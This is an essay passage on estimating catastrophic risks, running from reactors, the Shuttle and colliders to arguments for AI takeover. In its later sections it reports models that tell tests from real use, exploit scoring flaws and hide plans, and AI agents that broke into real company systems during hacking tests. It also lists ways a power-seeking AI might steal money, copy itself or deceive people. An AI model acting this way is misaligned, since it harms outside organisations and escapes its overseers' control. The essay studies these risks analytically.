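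Another dispute is whether old accidents are good evidence about present reactors. Operators changed their equipment and training after Three Mile Island, and newer designs rely less on pumps and outside power. Rasmussen's team warned against applying its figure to the reactors of the year 2000, which it expected to be safer. Judging newer reactors separately is reasonable, but it leaves each new generation with a short record. By the rule that Lipsitch and Inglesby applied to laboratories, a design that has run for 500 reactor-years without a meltdown could still have a risk as high as 3 in 500 per reactor each year.

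Near misses can add to the data. A study for the Commission screened 19,400 reports of incidents at American reactors from 1969 to 1979 and found 169 that could have led to a severe accident. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* reports that 52 of these were significant, with Three Mile Island first and the Browns Ferry fire second. Lewis and his colleagues had thought the Reactor Safety Study might underrate accidents caused by fires and earthquakes, and an earthquake later began the disaster at Fukushima.

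### The Space Shuttle

NASA was reluctant to calculate odds. "Statistics don't count for anything," its former head of reliability, Will Willoughby, said in IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989). Managers nevertheless put the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew at 1 in 100,000 per flight, while engineers put it at about 1 in 100, according to a 2011 news report that collectSPACE reproduced. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could expect to lose one Shuttle in about 270 years of daily launches.

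Accounts of the official figure differ. Bryan O'Connor, then NASA's director of Shuttle operations, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride* that the estimate before the first disaster was 1 in 10,000. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003.

| Estimated risk per flight | Chance of two or more losses in 135 flights |
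|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (managers) | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10,000 (O'Connor's account) | About 1 in 11,000 |
| 1 in 100 (engineers) | 39% |

The actual loss rate was 1 in 68. The managers' estimate was off by a factor of more than a thousand and the engineers' by a factor of less than two, although two losses are too few to determine the rate precisely.

Near the end of the programme, NASA's analysts used their current model of the Shuttle, which included 30 years of knowledge, to estimate the risk at important points in the past. They concluded that each of the first nine flights had a 1 in 9 chance of disaster, and each of the next 16, up to and including Challenger's last, a 1 in 10 chance. On those figures, even the engineers had underestimated the risk of the early flights by a factor of ten.

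The new figures may be too pessimistic. If they are right, there was only a 7% chance that the first 24 flights would all return safely, as they did. The analysts also knew which parts had failed, and this may have led them to overestimate how likely those failures were. But one loss in 25 flights is compatible with almost any risk per flight from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5, so the flight record can't show whether the new figures are too high.

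In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, Hamlin (2011) found that the risk hardly fell over those 25 flights because nobody had dealt with its main causes. It later fell in steps, after Challenger and Columbia, and by the end it was almost ten times lower than at the start. It also rose at times, when NASA traded safety margin for performance. Managers who took each safe return as proof that the shuttle was safe were learning much less from it than they thought.

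### Could a bomb ignite the air?

The remaining calculations have not been tested against an actual disaster, and most concern disasters that nobody would survive to record. The oldest is from the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Its physicists worried that an explosion might heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse, and that the energy released would trigger fusion in the next layer of air. Such a reaction can spread only if the burning region gains energy faster than it loses it.

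Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the analysis in a 1946 report from Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, judges that they refuted the danger fairly definitively, using well-established physics. They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect nitrogen to sustain the reaction, and that the reaction was even less likely to consume the whole atmosphere. They also acknowledged a "distant probability" that it might spread in a more complicated way than they had considered, and called for more work.

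The report contains no probability of catastrophe. The famous figure comes from an interview with Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, that the writer Pearl Buck published in 1959. By her account, Compton would have stopped the tests if the chance of destroying the world had been more than three in a million, and the calculations had put it slightly lower. Kent could find no basis for this figure. He asked Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem. Bethe replied through a colleague that Compton had probably made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large.

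As far as Kent knows, Compton never corrected the interview. If she quoted him correctly, he presented an argument that something could not happen as an estimate of its probability, which made the risk sound larger and better measured than it was.

Bomb designers have also made serious miscalculations. In 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, that yielded 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 its designers expected, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain that the designers understood the theory but had left the contribution of one form of lithium out of their model. That lithium supplied most of the energy. The designers were experts in a hard science who knew how much was at stake, and they worked at the same laboratory that had concluded a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere.

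### Colliders and the cosmic-ray argument

Particle colliders smash particles together at close to the speed of light. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened near New York in 2000, some people feared that it might create a strangelet, a clump of hypothetical "strange" matter. For a strangelet to destroy the Earth, strange matter would have to be stable, clumps of it would have to be able to carry a negative charge, and the collider would have to make such clumps. A clump would then have to survive being slowed down and absorb ordinary nuclei in a runaway reaction. Physicists had good theoretical arguments against the first three conditions.

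They also made an argument that relied less on theory. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been striking the Moon for 4.5 billion years, often at higher energies than any collider can reach. If such collisions made dangerous strangelets, the strangelets should have destroyed the Moon by now.

To turn this into a number, suppose the Moon has undergone the equivalent of k full runs of the collider, and each run has a probability p of catastrophe. The chance that the Moon would still exist is then about

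e^(−kp)

If k is 100,000 and p is 1 in 100,000, the Moon had a 37% chance of surviving. Its existence is therefore good evidence against a risk much higher than 1 in 100,000, but not against a lower one. Like Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' bound on natural extinction, this is an upper limit, and the true risk could be zero.

The value of k depends on assumptions. A strangelet made by a cosmic ray would hit the Moon at high speed and might break up, but one made by two beams meeting head-on could be nearly at rest. Wit Busza and colleagues, who reviewed the collider's safety, therefore gave several limits based on the Moon. Arnon Dar and colleagues instead considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Strangelets from those collisions could end up inside stars and destroy them, so the observed number of exploding stars sets a limit. Kent compiles the results for the collider's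 planned ten years.

| Evidence | Assumptions | Upper limit on the risk |
|---|---|---|
| The Moon survives | Least cautious | 1 in 50 billion |
| The Moon survives | Intermediate | 1 in 500,000 |
| The Moon survives | Most cautious | 1 in 100,000 |
| Few stars explode | Earth destroyed quickly | 1 in 50 million |
| Few stars explode | Earth destroyed slowly | 1 in 500,000 |

Limits based on the same Moon differ by a factor of 500,000. Kent doubts that the figures mean much without a statement of how confident to be in the assumptions, which neither group gave. He suggests that anyone who wants to rely on a limit alone should ask whether they would go ahead if the true risk were equal to it. A 1 in 50 million chance of killing 6 billion people is an average of 120 deaths, and no government would approve an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people.

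The physicists were more reassuring than their results justified. In the first version of their paper, Busza and colleagues wrote that a limit of about 1 in 10,000 on the risk left "a comfortable margin of error". Dar and colleagues wrote that the collider would be safe to run for 500 million years, but their limit allowed up to a 63% chance of destroying the planet over that time. Busza and colleagues removed their claim after Kent objected, and said their case rested on the theoretical arguments. By then, as Kent understands it, the US government had used the first version in approving the experiment.

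The cosmic-ray argument was later found to have another flaw. It takes the survival of the Earth and Moon as evidence, so it is open to the anthropic shadow objection. Tegmark and Bostrom repaired this in 2005 with their argument from the Earth's late formation, and put the risk from colliders below 1 in a trillion a year. By then the machine had been running for five years, its safety justified by the earlier argument. The new limit was tighter than Dar and colleagues', so in this case a flaw in the safety argument did not mean the danger was greater.

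### Black holes at CERN

The Large Hadron Collider, at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, raised a different worry because some theories with extra dimensions of space allow it to make microscopic black holes. Physicists expected any such hole to evaporate at once through a process that Stephen Hawking predicted but nobody has observed.

Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano responded in 2008 with a sequence of arguments, summarised by Ord and colleagues, in which each matters only if the one before it fails. First, several different theories predict that the holes would evaporate. Second, if they don't, cosmic rays would have been making them too, and any with an electric charge would have stopped inside the Earth long ago. Only neutral holes could have passed through harmlessly, so the danger requires holes that lose their charge quickly but do not evaporate, which current physics makes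 unlikely.

Giddings and Mangano calculated how fast a black hole would grow inside the Earth if it were neutral and stable. Under some theories, it would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume the planet. Under the theories in which it would take less time, such black holes would also consume white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even fast-moving ones. Astronomers see white dwarfs and neutron stars that are far too old for that to be happening.

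They gave no probability and concluded that there was no significant risk. The main strength of their case is that all three arguments would have to be wrong for it to fail. If each had a 1 in 100 chance of being wrong, and they failed independently, all three would fail 1 time in a million. The arguments share some physics, so the true figure would be higher, but the case is still stronger than one that relies on Hawking radiation alone.

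### When the argument itself may be wrong

All these calculations have one gap in common. A report that puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 in a billion gives the chance if its reasoning is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Either X happens and the argument is sound, or X happens and it is not. These cases cannot overlap, so their probabilities add up:

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

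Here P(X|A) is the chance of X given that A holds. Ord and colleagues take a calculated risk of 10⁻⁹, a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is:

10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

The total is about a thousand times the published figure, and almost all of it comes from the second term. Even if the physicists refined their estimate from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹⁵, the total would still be about 1 in a million.

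The formula follows from the rules of probability, so only its inputs are open to dispute, and they affect the result a great deal. The table holds the calculated risk at 1 in a billion and varies the other two inputs.

| Chance that the argument is flawed | Catastrophe 1 in 10 if flawed | 1 in 1,000 if flawed | 1 in a million if flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 91 million |
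| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 910 million |

Ord and colleagues use records of human error to gauge the chance of a flaw. Journals retract about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers, but according to one statistical model, the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received the same scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong. In a sample of papers from two leading journals, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly in rounding or copying.

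They also divide failures into those of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was a failure of theory, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats the planet. Castle Bravo was a failure of the model. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 to a failure of calculation, because one team's software used imperial units and another's expected metric. Longer arguments give more chances for each kind of failure. Dar and colleagues needed about 30 steps, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each would give the whole argument a 0.3% chance of being wrong.

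These rates are a rough guide at best. A misplaced decimal in a medical paper is weak evidence about the reliability of a physics argument that many hostile readers have checked. Most errors also do not change a conclusion, and the formula should use only the probability of an error that does.

The chance of catastrophe if the argument fails is even harder to estimate, because it again requires choosing a prior, this time for the danger without that argument. For the Large Hadron Collider, Ord and colleagues supposed that society would tolerate an expected 1,000 deaths and that the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. The chance of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15%, which they thought too bold to assume without further argument.

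A physicist could estimate the chance of disaster if the collider's safety case is mistaken. Strangelets would still have to exist, and every other condition for disaster would still have to hold. If there were five conditions, each with a 1 in 10 chance, the probability of disaster would be 1 in 100,000. That is well under 0.15%, though the conditions are not independent and the 1 in 10 is a guess. I find the critics' formula more convincing than their argument on this point.

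### Does the formula inflate every risk?

A small chance that a calculation is flawed has almost no effect on estimates of ordinary risks. It might change a figure of 10% to 10.001%. Doubt can also lower an estimate, as when an argument concludes that disaster is nearly certain. But if the calculated figure is very low, any substantial change must be an increase.

Very low estimates can still be right. The chance of winning a large lottery is less than 1 in a million, and the fact that the calculation might be flawed is no reason to raise it to 1 in 1,000. If the draw were biased, the bias would be no more likely to favour one ticket than any other, so the chance of winning would still be tiny. Ord and colleagues similarly argue that dropping a pencil is no more likely to end the world than holding on to it, because no known mechanism links dropping it to such an outcome.

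They also apply the formula to their own paper. Someone who thinks there is a 90% chance that their paper is wrong and the published 10⁻⁹ should stand must still give 10% weight to 10⁻⁶. The result is about 10⁻⁷, a hundred times the published figure.

The Shuttle shows how useful this would have been. An astronaut who was 90% sure of the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 and 10% sure of the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 should have put the risk at about 1 in 1,000. After Challenger, the same astronaut should have been about 99% sure that the engineers were right. The engineers knew the Shuttle, and nobody has an equivalent second estimate for colliders.

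Independent arguments can lower the total. If a second argument reaches the same conclusion by a different route, and also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, both fail 1 time in a million. Ord and colleagues also recommend having separate teams repeat the calculations and appointing a "red team" to argue that the danger is real.

### Mirror life

Calculations from theory suggest that mirror life could be dangerous. Many of the molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and all known life uses the same form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists published *Confronting risks of mirror life* in the journal Science, together with a technical report of about 300 pages. Nobody has made such an organism, and the scientists thought it was at least a decade away.

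They argued that immune systems rely largely on the shape of bacteria's molecules to recognise and destroy them, so a mirror bacterium might escape many of those defences in people, animals and plants at once. The viruses and other predators that limit ordinary bacteria might not be able to attack it either. They concluded that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless strong new evidence shows it would be safe.

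They had no past outbreak to point to, and their case did not depend on a probability. It was persuasive partly because Adamala and some of the others had worked towards mirror cells themselves and were arguing against their own research. Biologists can also test parts of the mechanism with mirror-image molecules, which are not alive and cannot spread. Not building mirror cells would sacrifice little, because most of the hoped-for medical benefits come from the molecules alone. The agreement is impressive, but people choose whether to sign a joint paper, so the number of signatories does not measure opinion among biologists in general.

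The main objections are that the restrictions could reach too far and that the harm is uncertain. Ting Zhu, a biochemist in China who builds mirror-image molecules, argued in Nature in 2025 against stopping that work because a mirror organism is still a distant prospect. It is also uncertain whether a mirror bacterium could find enough food to thrive outside a laboratory, or whether immune systems would be as ineffective against it as the argument requires. Under the formula of Ord and colleagues, each doubt about the reasoning here lowers the estimated risk instead of raising it.

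The Institut Pasteur in Paris hosted a conference on mirror life in June 2025, where scientists discussed which lines of research to rule out. In January 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists considered mirror life, among other threats, when it set its Doomsday Clock, and noted that governments had not yet agreed on a plan for addressing mirror life.

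## Chains of argument: catastrophes with no precedent and no agreed mechanism

Biologists can test parts of the case against mirror life, but other proposed catastrophes have no past cases and very little that anyone can test yet. The argument that they could happen is a chain of claims, and any probability comes from judging how likely each claim is.

### What makes a pathway concrete

A pathway to catastrophe is less concrete if nobody can say who would act or what they would do, if it depends on a technology that does not exist, or if experts have no shared model of how it would work. It is least concrete if no observation would count against it. Nuclear war by false alarm has never happened, but the weapons, radars and procedures that could lead to it exist. Accounts of a takeover by advanced AI usually don't specify what kind of system would do it, when or how.

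A risk estimate can be useful without past cases. The Reactor Safety Study had no core melts to count, and it was probably wrong by a factor of only about three. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the arguments people make about AI risk, found two speakers who held that a valid estimate needs both past cases and a known mechanism. That rule would exclude the reactor estimate and any estimate for AI takeover. AI takeover is harder to estimate than a core melt because it lacks both kinds of evidence.

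Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, list the steps an argument for an AI catastrophe usually has to cover: something goes wrong with an AI system or how people use it, the harm spreads, efforts to stop it fail, it becomes a civilisation-wide disaster, and humanity fails to recover. Each step needs its own evidence. Proving that AI can do severe harm does not establish that it can cause extinction, because people live in many places and can adapt.

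Proposed pathways from AI to catastrophe differ in how concrete they are.

| Pathway | Who or what does the harm | Best understood | Least understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse for known harms | People with AI tools | How a pathogen or a cyberattack does damage | How much AI adds to what attackers can already do |
| Loss of control | A capable AI system with an objective nobody intended | Ways to gain power, such as money and hacking | Whether a system would seek power, and whether people could stop it |
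| Gradual loss of influence | No single actor | Separate trends, such as the automation of work | Whether the trends combine and become irreversible |

Misuse is the most concrete risk because the harm is familiar. Loss of control is less concrete. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) lists ways an AI system might gain power, such as stealing or earning money, hacking into computers to run copies of itself, and paying or deceiving people into working for it. He points out that all of these have limits. For example, a chip factory costs billions of dollars, and laboratory work takes time and is hard to hide. Nobody knows whether a future system would try any of this, or how good the defences would be by then.

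Gradual loss of influence is the least concrete scenario. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a future in which AI replaces people in the economy, culture and government. Institutions that no longer depend on people slowly stop serving them, even though no AI system attacks anyone.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in such accounts feedback only ever makes matters worse and society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition, whereas in the past people have often resisted new technologies or changed their course. He is right that a smooth slide is unlikely, but resistance can also fail. It is hard to say what would refute the scenario, because if people won back some influence, a critic could call the prediction wrong and a supporter could call the recovery a pause. The main question is whether the loss of influence would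 be permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki note that handing decisions to AI is not enough to make it so, because people may keep the power to take them back.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith, who worked at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated the probability of loss of control by splitting the argument into six premises. The premises concern AI systems, labeled "strategic systems" in the table, that outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as research or military strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what power over people would achieve. Each probability assumes that the premises above it are true.

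| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070 people can afford to build strategic systems | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some unsafe ones seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until almost everyone has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
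| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is about 5%. Carlsmith called it highly unstable and said his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood and whatever was on his mind. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. Raising just two of the probabilities would double the original 5%: the chance that safe systems are much harder to build, from 40% to 65%, and the chance that the damage grows into a takeover, from 40% to 50%.

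Small disagreements about the premises matter because their probabilities are multiplied together. If every premise goes up by ten percentage points, with the last one capped at 100%, the product is about 13%. If every premise goes down by ten points, it is 1.6%, about an eighth as much. Yet hardly anyone could explain why a premise deserves 65% and not 55%. Carlsmith's own low and high values gave results from about 1% to about 40%.

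### Is such a product too low or too high?

The product may be too low because it covers only one route to catastrophe. Carlsmith calls it a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI. Someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive, or a system that doesn't meet his definition might still seek power. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. He leaves out misuse.

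An estimate may also understate how closely the steps are linked. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, by assuming a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages. Trump won, and Silver later accepted that his reasoning had been wrong. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, thinks Silver probably ignored the correlation between stages. A candidate who survives one stage is probably stronger than he looked, so his chances at the next should go up. A 50% chance at the first stage and an 80% chance at each of the other five would have given Trump a 16% chance of winning the nomination.

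Carlsmith correctly asked how likely each premise was if the earlier ones were true. But he warns that people may not fully imagine the earlier premises being true, and so treat the premises as less connected than they are. People also hesitate to call anything nearly certain, so splitting an argument into more premises lowers its estimated probability. Someone who never goes above 90% for any premise would give a sound argument at most a 53% chance if it had six premises, and at most 12% if it had twenty.

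The opposite criticism is that people accept a vivid chain of argument too easily. A detailed story can seem more likely than a more general one that includes it, an error called the conjunction fallacy. People also hesitate to give very low probabilities, which titotal calls humility bias. In titotal's example, a man who knows little about volcanoes thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that Yellowstone will not have a giant eruption in the next 50 years, so he puts the chance at 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. If two links in a chain should each be given 1% and a modest assessor gives each 10%, the product is a hundred times too high.

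Carlsmith shared some of these doubts. His scenario felt to him like one very specific way for the future to go, and most of the people he discussed it with were already worried about it. As a check, he rebuilt the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He doubted that this removed much bias, because by then he was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

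No standard correction exists, because which bias is stronger depends on who is estimating. If six uncertain figures are multiplied together and each is typically off by a factor of 1.5 in a random direction, the product is typically off by a factor of about 2.7. If one mistaken outlook pushes all six in the same direction, the product is off by a factor of about 11. The second case is more worrying for AI, where the same general view of technology shapes every answer.

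### Reference classes for AI

Another approach is to skip the chain of argument and ask how often comparable events have ended badly. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff collected reference classes for estimating the chance that AI more capable than people would cause human extinction. The table gives his weighted averages over 50 years.

| Reference class | What he measures | Average | Range |
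|---|---|---|---|
| Newly capable species | Share of other species that die out | 6.7% | 0–67% |
| Threatening inventions | Chance of human extinction, given none so far | 3.9% | 0.6–6.3% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | 2.3% | Almost 0–59% |
| AI systems so far | Harmful incidents, extrapolated to 8 billion deaths | 0.07% | 0–0.1% |
| Known extinction threats | Estimated chance of extinction, for example from asteroids | 0.005% | 0–0.06% |

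The average chance of extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combines the classes.

The estimate drawn from displaced species depends heavily on which species the analyst groups with humans. About half of all large animal species died out shortly after humans arrived, so the rate is 50% if humans are the only relevant case. But other great apes are intelligent too, and Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions that they caused. Spreading the same losses over the eight living great ape species gives 6%, and over about 450 primate species, 0.1%. Carlsmith also doubts the comparison, because chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people will control much of how they build AI.

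No invention has wiped out humanity, so the rate for threatening inventions comes entirely from the prior and the length of the list. Freitas-Groff uses the Jeffreys prior. After n inventions without an extinction, it puts the chance that the next one causes extinction at

0.5 / (n + 1)

Counting seven inventions gives an estimate of about 6%, and counting eighty gives 0.6%, close to the two ends of his range. An analyst who counts "weapons" as one invention will therefore estimate a higher risk from AI than one who counts gunpowder, poison gas and the atomic bomb separately.

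People also compare AI to the Industrial Revolution, which changed how most people live but did not come close to ending humanity. Freitas-Groff estimates that a major invention has about a 14% chance of transforming society. That estimate is evidence about how much AI will change the world, but not about whether people will survive it.

He offers these rates as a starting point, and they help show what a given estimate relies on. A car recall has little in common with extinction, so the product figures are barely relevant. Of the other classes, only displaced species can support a figure above 10%. Anyone whose estimate is that high either finds that comparison convincing or has reasons other than reference classes.

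### The case against using the numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think none of these figures should guide policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic and argue that all three fail for AI.

An inductive estimate starts from past cases. Car insurers can use different sets of past accidents and still get estimates within perhaps 20% of each other. For AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps predict whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, the main uncertainties.

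A deductive estimate starts from a reliable model of the world. Asteroid estimates succeed because scientists can combine the impact record with physics. They use data from nuclear tests to calculate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. For AI, some researchers have tried to predict how much computing power human-level systems will need by comparing computers with the brain. Narayanan and Kapoor find the assumptions behind these predictions weak. Even a correct prediction would not show whether people would lose control of such systems.

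That leaves subjective estimates, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) agrees that there is no standard method for calculating the probability of an AI catastrophe. Surveyed AI researchers have given estimates from 0% to 100%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). The 241 language models in that study mostly gave estimates near 10%, but they were trained on much the same texts, so their agreement adds little evidence.

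Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record, which might justify trusting a forecaster's judgement, cannot show whether that forecaster exaggerates rare risks. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one who reports it and one who never gives a figure below 1%. Under a standard scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better.

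That figure is too pessimistic. It assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions, and that the questions cover the whole range from impossible to certain. If both answered the same questions, all about events with a true chance below 1%, a little over a thousand questions would be enough. The second forecaster would expect about eleven of 1,100 such events to happen, but only five or six would. So a forecaster's record can show whether they exaggerate rare risks, if it covers enough of those risks. It still might not show who is right about AI, because skill at forecasting other rare events may not carry over.

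Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that published estimates are too high, because people who fear AI are more likely to study it or to take up forecasting. They set aside reasons why estimates might be too low, on the grounds that anyone who wants to restrict other people's freedom has to justify doing so. That principle settles who bears the burden of proof in politics, but it isn't evidence that the risk is small.

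### What the defenders of estimates reply

One reply is that governments act on some probability whether or not they state it. Suppose a safety measure would remove a risk entirely and would cost a thousandth as much as the harm. A government that compares expected costs and rejects the measure is acting as if the risk were below 1 in 1,000. If the government states its estimate, others can challenge it.

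Narayanan and Kapoor imply a figure too. When the head of a US regulator called herself an optimist because she put the chance of disaster at only 15%, they remarked that this was about a thousand times what they would call optimistic. That implies they would call a chance of roughly 0.015% optimistic. They also write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader commenting on the essay reasonably asked how they could know that if the uncertainty is so great.

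They would instead have governments choose policies that help at many possible levels of risk, even a negligible one. This is sensible where such policies exist, but it gives little guidance on expensive restrictions, which are the policies in dispute. Their stronger argument is that a guess gains authority once someone writes it as a percentage.

Defenders also point out that low confidence in an estimate does not mean the risk is low. Someone who has no idea whether a risk is 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% or 10%, and gives each the same weight, has an average estimate of 2.8%, almost all of it from the highest figure. A sceptic can reply that the equal weights are also a guess, and that adding 0.001% and 0.0001% to the list would lower the average to about 1.9%. Even so, being unsure is not a reason to treat the risk as zero.

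*Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) recommends that people who evaluate AI report the strength of the evidence behind each estimate, as Willis and colleagues do. Evaluators can also give a range instead of a single figure. For example, they might say that an event is at least as likely as two coin flips both landing heads, but no more likely than one flip landing heads, which is a range of 25% to 50%.

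Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised a problem that better labelling would not solve. Asteroid estimates usually give the risk if nobody tries to deflect the asteroid. There is no equivalent estimate for AI, because getting a system to do what people want is part of making a product that sells. Two forecasters could agree about the technology and still give very different figures because one assumes that developers will take more care.

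### Estimates that depend on the starting description

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* (2026) argues that even perfect reasoners might never agree on the probability of an unprecedented catastrophe. It calls a probability canonical if all reasonable scientific frameworks reach about the same value from the available evidence. The chance of an asteroid impact is canonical, because new measurements of the asteroid's orbit move everyone's estimates towards the same value.

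The essay contrasts two descriptions of advanced AI. One, which it links to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, compares AI to an approaching asteroid. The other, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, compares building it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, because everyone alive today will eventually die without it. By Bayes' theorem, evidence changes the odds between two theories only if one of them predicted it better, so the odds stay where they started if both predicted the world so far equally well.

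The starting odds depend on which theories a description makes simple. The author measures a theory's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can express it, and each extra binary digit in the program halves the theory's prior probability. Suppose one group of theories puts the risk at 90% and another at 1%. If a description makes the high-risk theories ten digits shorter, their starting odds are about 1,000 to 1 and the overall estimate is close to 90%. The estimate is close to 1% if the description makes the low-risk theories ten digits shorter instead.

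New evidence may not help if each side reads it differently. If an AI system finds many unknown security flaws, someone who expects disaster may conclude that its abilities are growing faster than people can control them. Someone who expects institutions to cope may see a warning that will lead to regulation, and lower their estimate of the risk.

The event is also hard to define. No finite stretch of history can prove that humanity will never recover from a loss. Any practical rule for deciding which possible futures count will misclassify some of them, and people with different outlooks will choose different rules.

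The author overstates the case by claiming that even a thousand years of safe AI would leave the starting odds unchanged. If a theory puts the risk at a constant 1% a year, the chance of a thousand safe years is only about 1 in 23,000, so that record would refute it. The argument works better for theories in which the danger begins only when AI reaches a level it has not yet reached, because those theories can predict the same present while disagreeing completely about the future.

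The proposed remedy is for rival camps to agree in advance on precursors, events that would have to come before a catastrophe, and on what each would mean. The essay's example is an AI system illegally acquiring $100 million of computing resources on its own. Suppose one theory gives this a 50% chance within five years and another gives it 1%. If it happens in that time, the odds in favour of the first theory are multiplied by 50. If it does not, the odds in favour of the second roughly double.

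### Models and laboratory evidence

Quantitative risk models would make the pathway more concrete because analysts would have to name its steps. *Dark Speculation* (2025) proposes combining such models with imagined scenarios, since analysts can't assign a probability to an event that nobody has described. A larger set of scenarios would still be incomplete, as is any list of possible reactor accidents.

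Researchers can also test single links in a chain of argument. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches Carlsmith's premises to narrower claims, such as whether AI systems can tell that they are in training, whether they develop goals that conflict with human ones, and whether they seek power to achieve those goals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes some evidence from experiments, which have found models that can distinguish a test from real use, that exploit flaws in how a test measures performance, and that learn to hide plans to do so.

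Results like these can raise Carlsmith's 5% total by only a limited amount. If experiments proved that safe strategic systems are much harder to build, the premise he put at 40%, the total would rise to 13%. If progress in AI proved only that strategic systems are possible, it would rise from 5% to 8%. Disproving either premise would reduce the risk by this route to zero, though other routes would remain.

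### Are break-ins by AI agents near misses?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About a week after the attack, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test's scoring worked. Anthropic, another AI developer, disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests.

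The intrusions succeeded, so they were security failures rather than near misses, but they did not go far towards an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith's chain requires more than $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and then a permanent loss of human power. The break-ins did nothing on that scale, and OpenAI moved to contain its agents once it identified them.

They are better evidence about the earlier links in the argument. Agents took harmful actions that nobody had asked for, the barriers around them failed, and their developer was slow to notice. The agents also broke into another company's systems to understand a test, which fits Carlsmith's argument that extra access and resources help with almost any objective. But it also fits a simpler explanation, that a developer gave agents a hacking task and did not isolate the test properly.

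No AI system has ever defeated every attempt to stop it, so analysts have no record from elsewhere for estimating the rest of the chain, just as they have none for the last step to nuclear war. The incidents are a reason to raise estimates of how often containment fails, but they are little help in estimating how often such a failure would lead to catastrophe.

Counting more incidents would not fill that gap. titotal describes a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks whose death tolls follow a clear power law. Extending the curve to the whole human population gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction by terrorism within 50 years. titotal warns against taking this estimate seriously, because the data cover three orders of magnitude and the extrapolation covers another seven. A slight bend in the curve could make the result a thousand times smaller. AI incidents have caused far fewer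 recorded deaths, and they involved weaker systems than the ones people fear.

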